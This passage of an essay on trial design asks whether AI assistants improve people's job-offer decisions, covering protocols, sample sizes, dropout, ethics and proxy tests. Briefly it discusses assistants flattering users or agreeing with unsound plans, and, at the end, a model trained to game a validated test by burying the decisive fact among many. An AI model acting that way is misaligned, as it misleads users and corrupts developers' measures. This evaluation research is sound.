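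Staggered roll-outs are less suitable for assistants than for hospital training. A new model could be released, taxes could change or the job market could weaken just as one site starts using the assistant, and with few sites researchers couldn't easily separate those effects from the assistant's. They can randomise individuals instead, because one person's conversation rarely affects another participant's.

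### Blinding

People know whether they have talked to an assistant. Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they assessed, mainly because nobody could hide the AI from participants and staff. The cataract trial is registered as "triple blind", but patients surely know whether they are using a chatbot or reading a brochure.

As in trials of decision aids, it is mainly a problem for ratings if participants know which group they are in. Researchers can reduce the problem by calling the study a comparison of two ways to prepare for a decision, without saying which they expect to work better. When both groups use an assistant, participants needn't know which version they have. In any trial, the people who mark the knowledge tests and calculate value congruence can work without knowing who was in which group.

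### A protocol for job offers

The following trial compares using an assistant with using web search and a two-page worksheet. The worksheet lists topics to check, such as tax, rent and notice periods, and asks people to consider other options and what matters to them. The assistant therefore has to do better than a cheap alternative that any careers office could provide.

1. On the first day, before random assignment, participants give their values, their leaning and the role they want in the decision on a separate survey website.
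2. On the second day, chance assigns them to an hour with the assistant or an hour with web search and the worksheet.
3. Straight afterwards, they take a knowledge test, give their values and leaning again, and complete the Decisional Conflict Scale.
4. Within a week of the employer's deadline, they send a copy of their reply, with names removed, and say who made the decision.
5. After one month and six months, they complete the Decision Regret Scale, rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and say whether they are in the new job.

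Participants record their values outside the chat because even a neutral conversation can change those values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most first spent up to ten minutes chatting with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. Compared with people who had read a fixed AI-written text, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, such as success and independence, relative to their ties to others. The differences were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

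The participants were advising strangers and rated their values in general, so the effect on someone considering their own job offer could be different. But even a temporary shift in values can have lasting results if that person answers the employer the same evening. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how far their values moved, so researchers couldn't identify who was affected by asking participants whether they liked the model.

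The woman also needs to give scores that don't depend on her mistakes about the facts. On the first day she gives weights to family time, pay and growth, as before. For pay, she scores a range of possible changes in what she has left after tax and rent, instead of giving a single score to "moving". She might give 8 out of 10 to £670 more a month, 4 to no change and 3 to £70 less. Once the researchers find that moving would leave her £70 a month worse off, they use the 3, and staying beats moving by 4.95 to 4.80.

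She can score different amounts of family time in the same way, so researchers can calculate a total for an option nobody had considered on the first day, such as working from home three days a week. Her scores for growth are still her own forecasts.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register one primary outcome, which is the share of people whose actual choice has the highest total by this calculation. They choose it in advance because the protocol produces more than a dozen outcomes. If 12 unrelated outcomes each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

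The woman's totals differ by only 0.15, so neither choice would be a serious mistake. Researchers should repeat the analysis without people whose totals are nearly tied. They can do this safely if the totals come only from values people gave before random assignment and from facts that don't depend on the group they were assigned to.

The knowledge test has about ten questions tailored to each offer, mostly about facts that could change the choice. Participants take it only after the session, because taking it beforehand would show participants in both groups what to look up. Tundealao and colleagues suspect this happened in their trial. A secondary outcome is the share of people who both know the decisive facts and choose in line with their values. This excludes anyone who reaches the right option through a false belief.

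To record who made the decision, researchers can adapt the Control Preferences Scale. Sepucha and colleagues found versions of it in nine of the 86 trials they examined. People pick one of five statements, which for an assistant might be:

- I made the decision myself.
- I made it after seriously considering the assistant's advice.
- The assistant and I shared responsibility for it.
- The assistant in effect decided, after taking my views into account.
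- I left the decision to the assistant.

Participants answer a similar question about a partner or parent. They also say beforehand which role they want, because someone who wants to share a decision isn't worse off for doing so. The researchers would look for people who wanted to decide for themselves but left the decision to the assistant. Allen and colleagues counted the first three roles as active, and by that standard more than 80% of patients were active both before and after the switch. With an assistant, the third role should be analyzed separately, since only the user has to live with the result. People may also misjudge how much the assistant influenced them, so researchers should check the conversation to see who first suggested the option the user chose.

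The other outcomes make the results comparable with earlier research. Witteman and colleagues recommend that trials of values exercises report decisional conflict, the decisions made, value congruence and regret. SUNDAE, a 26-item checklist from 2018 for reporting evaluations of decision aids, includes the aid's content and how researchers measured its effects. For an assistant, a full report would also include the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the dates of use and any tools it had, such as web search.

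### How many people the trial needs

The trial should have an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. When the outcome is a share of people, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false positive. If the assistant raises value congruence from 50% to 60%,

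n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.10² = 385.

For an average score with standard deviation s and a difference of d between the groups, the formula is

n = 2 × 7.85 × s² ÷ d².

If regret scores have a standard deviation of 15, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group (2 × 7.85 × 15² ÷ 1.23²) to detect a difference of 1.23 points, which is about the size of the one in the Cochrane review. A trial with 385 people per group would probably miss such a difference, so finding no clear effect on regret wouldn't show that the assistant didn't help.

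A gain of 10 percentage points may be too much to expect. The values exercises that Witteman and colleagues reviewed reduced choices at odds with people's values by only 4 points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 54% would take about 2,450 people per group, slightly more than for regret. An assistant also gives information and suggests options, so it might do better than an exercise alone, but a pilot study is too small to show whether it does. The researchers should say in advance what gain would be large enough to matter and recruit enough people to detect it.

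The starting rate matters less. People choosing between two options would reach 50% by tossing a coin. If the comparison group reached 70%, a trial would need about 290 people per group to detect a rise to 80%.

### Varied decisions, dropout and model updates

Job offers differ far more than heart pumps do. Using each person's own weights accounts for some of this variation, but someone still has to establish the facts of every offer. At two hours per person, 770 participants would take 1,540 hours, close to a year's work for one researcher. An assistant could draft each answer key, but a person should check it against the contract and official sources, because an assistant might make the same mistakes in the key as in the conversation.

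Dropout is a bigger threat if it differs between the groups. In the heart-pump trial, the six-month survey was missing for 27% of patients who enrolled before the switch and 41% of those who enrolled after it, most often because they had died. Participants with job offers are more likely to drop out because they lose interest or are embarrassed by a choice that went badly. Suppose 60% of those who reply in the assistant group chose in line with their values, but 30% of the group don't reply, and only 30% of the non-repliers chose in line with theirs. The true rate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51%, so an apparent gain of 10 percentage points over a rate of 50% shrinks to 1 point.

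To keep 385 people per group with 20% dropout, researchers would have to recruit about 480 per group. They can limit dropout by measuring the primary outcome soon after the deadline, when a single message is enough to collect it. They should also report how the result would change if people who didn't reply had chosen worse than those who did.

Developers may update or withdraw a model during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, notes that updates and small differences in wording can change a model's output, which makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available until all sessions are finished. If an update is unavoidable, they should record its date and compare people who took part in the same weeks, so both groups faced the same job market. Users may have a newer model by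 the time the six-month results arrive. The knowledge and congruence results are ready months earlier, which is another reason to make one of them the primary outcome.

### Privacy, family and the ethics of a worse assistant

The conversations would contain salaries, contracts and details about people who never agreed to take part. A participant might describe her mother's illness or her sister's marriage. Researchers can ask participants to leave out names. They can also delete each offer letter after extracting the facts they need, and store conversations separately from contact details. Neither a participant's current employer nor the new one should learn that she is in the trial. Tundealao and colleagues ran their chatbot within the university's medical systems and required personal accounts, which gives participants more protection than a consumer app with default settings.

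A choice that suits the woman may be bad for her mother, and a trial that measures only the woman's outcomes would not detect this. With everyone's consent, researchers could ask a partner or close relative about their own well-being and regret. The heart-pump trial enrolled patients together with carers. In the kidney trial, the decision aid was associated with a further fall of 4.5 points in carers' decisional conflict after adjustment, but only 13 carers in the decision-aid group contributed to that result. The aid made no difference to patients' decisional conflict. Participants from the same household should be in the same trial group, because they will probably discuss what they learn.

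Testing a worse assistant on real decisions is harder to justify than testing one on imagined quarrels. Researchers shouldn't tell a model to flatter people who are about to quit their jobs. They can compare two versions that a developer might reasonably release, as long as nobody yet knows which leads to better decisions. An independent committee should monitor complaints and early results, and stop the trial if one version is clearly doing harm.

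If researchers mark the knowledge test immediately, they will know that the woman wrongly expects an extra £670 a month, and letting her sign the contract would be hard to justify. But if they correct her, her choice no longer shows the assistant's effect. One solution is to prepare the answer key only after the decision deadline, using information that was available when she decided. Participants would agree to this in advance, and both groups would receive a tax calculator and advice to check their figures.

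Some ethics committees would object that the researchers had chosen not to know. In that case, participants could state their choice after the session, receive corrections and then reply to the employer. The stated choice would become the primary outcome, and comparing it with the real one would show how many participants changed their minds after the corrections. This design is fairer to participants, but they may think less carefully about a choice they know isn't final.

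### Which cheaper tests a developer could validate

A developer can't run such a trial for every new model, but could use one to find out which cheaper tests predict its results. Several candidates need no new participants:

- how often the model agrees with sound plans and with unsound ones;
- whether its recommendation changes when a user gives family time a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.40;
- how many of the decisive facts and reasonable options it mentions;
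- how well simulated users choose after talking to it.

Others, such as a short knowledge test or a satisfaction rating, need people but no follow-up.

Existing studies give reason to doubt some of these measures. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, and they recommend testing with users before release. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* reports that users' ratings of helpfulness were independent of clinical quality. Because these two measures are unrelated, they can't both closely track decision quality, so a developer would need to find out which one does, if either.

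A knowledge test on the day seems the most promising measure, because a false belief about pay or rent can lead directly to a wrong choice. Checking which facts and options the model mentions comes next, but people can overlook a fact even when it is on the screen. Satisfaction is probably the weakest measure, because people have often liked advice that didn't help them.

The developer needs to know whether a version of the assistant that scores higher on an inexpensive measure, such as user satisfaction, also leads to better decisions when people are randomly assigned to it. A correlation between scores and good choices among the users of one model isn't enough to show this. People with easy decisions may enjoy the conversation more and also choose well, so satisfaction could predict good choices even if making the assistant more pleasant improved none of them.

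Checking whether a test ranks versions of an assistant correctly requires several versions. A test with no predictive value has a 50% chance of picking the better of two versions, but only a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five correctly. A trial of five versions with 385 people for each would need 1,925 participants, and it could still give the wrong order for versions that differ by only a few points. Developers could share the cost by testing their models in one trial, with an independent group holding the data.

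A validated test can also become invalid. If developers train a model to mention more facts, it may list 30 and bury the one about tax. The assistant would then score higher on the test while leaving people less well informed. Developers would therefore have to repeat the trial from time to time, especially after using the test as a training target.
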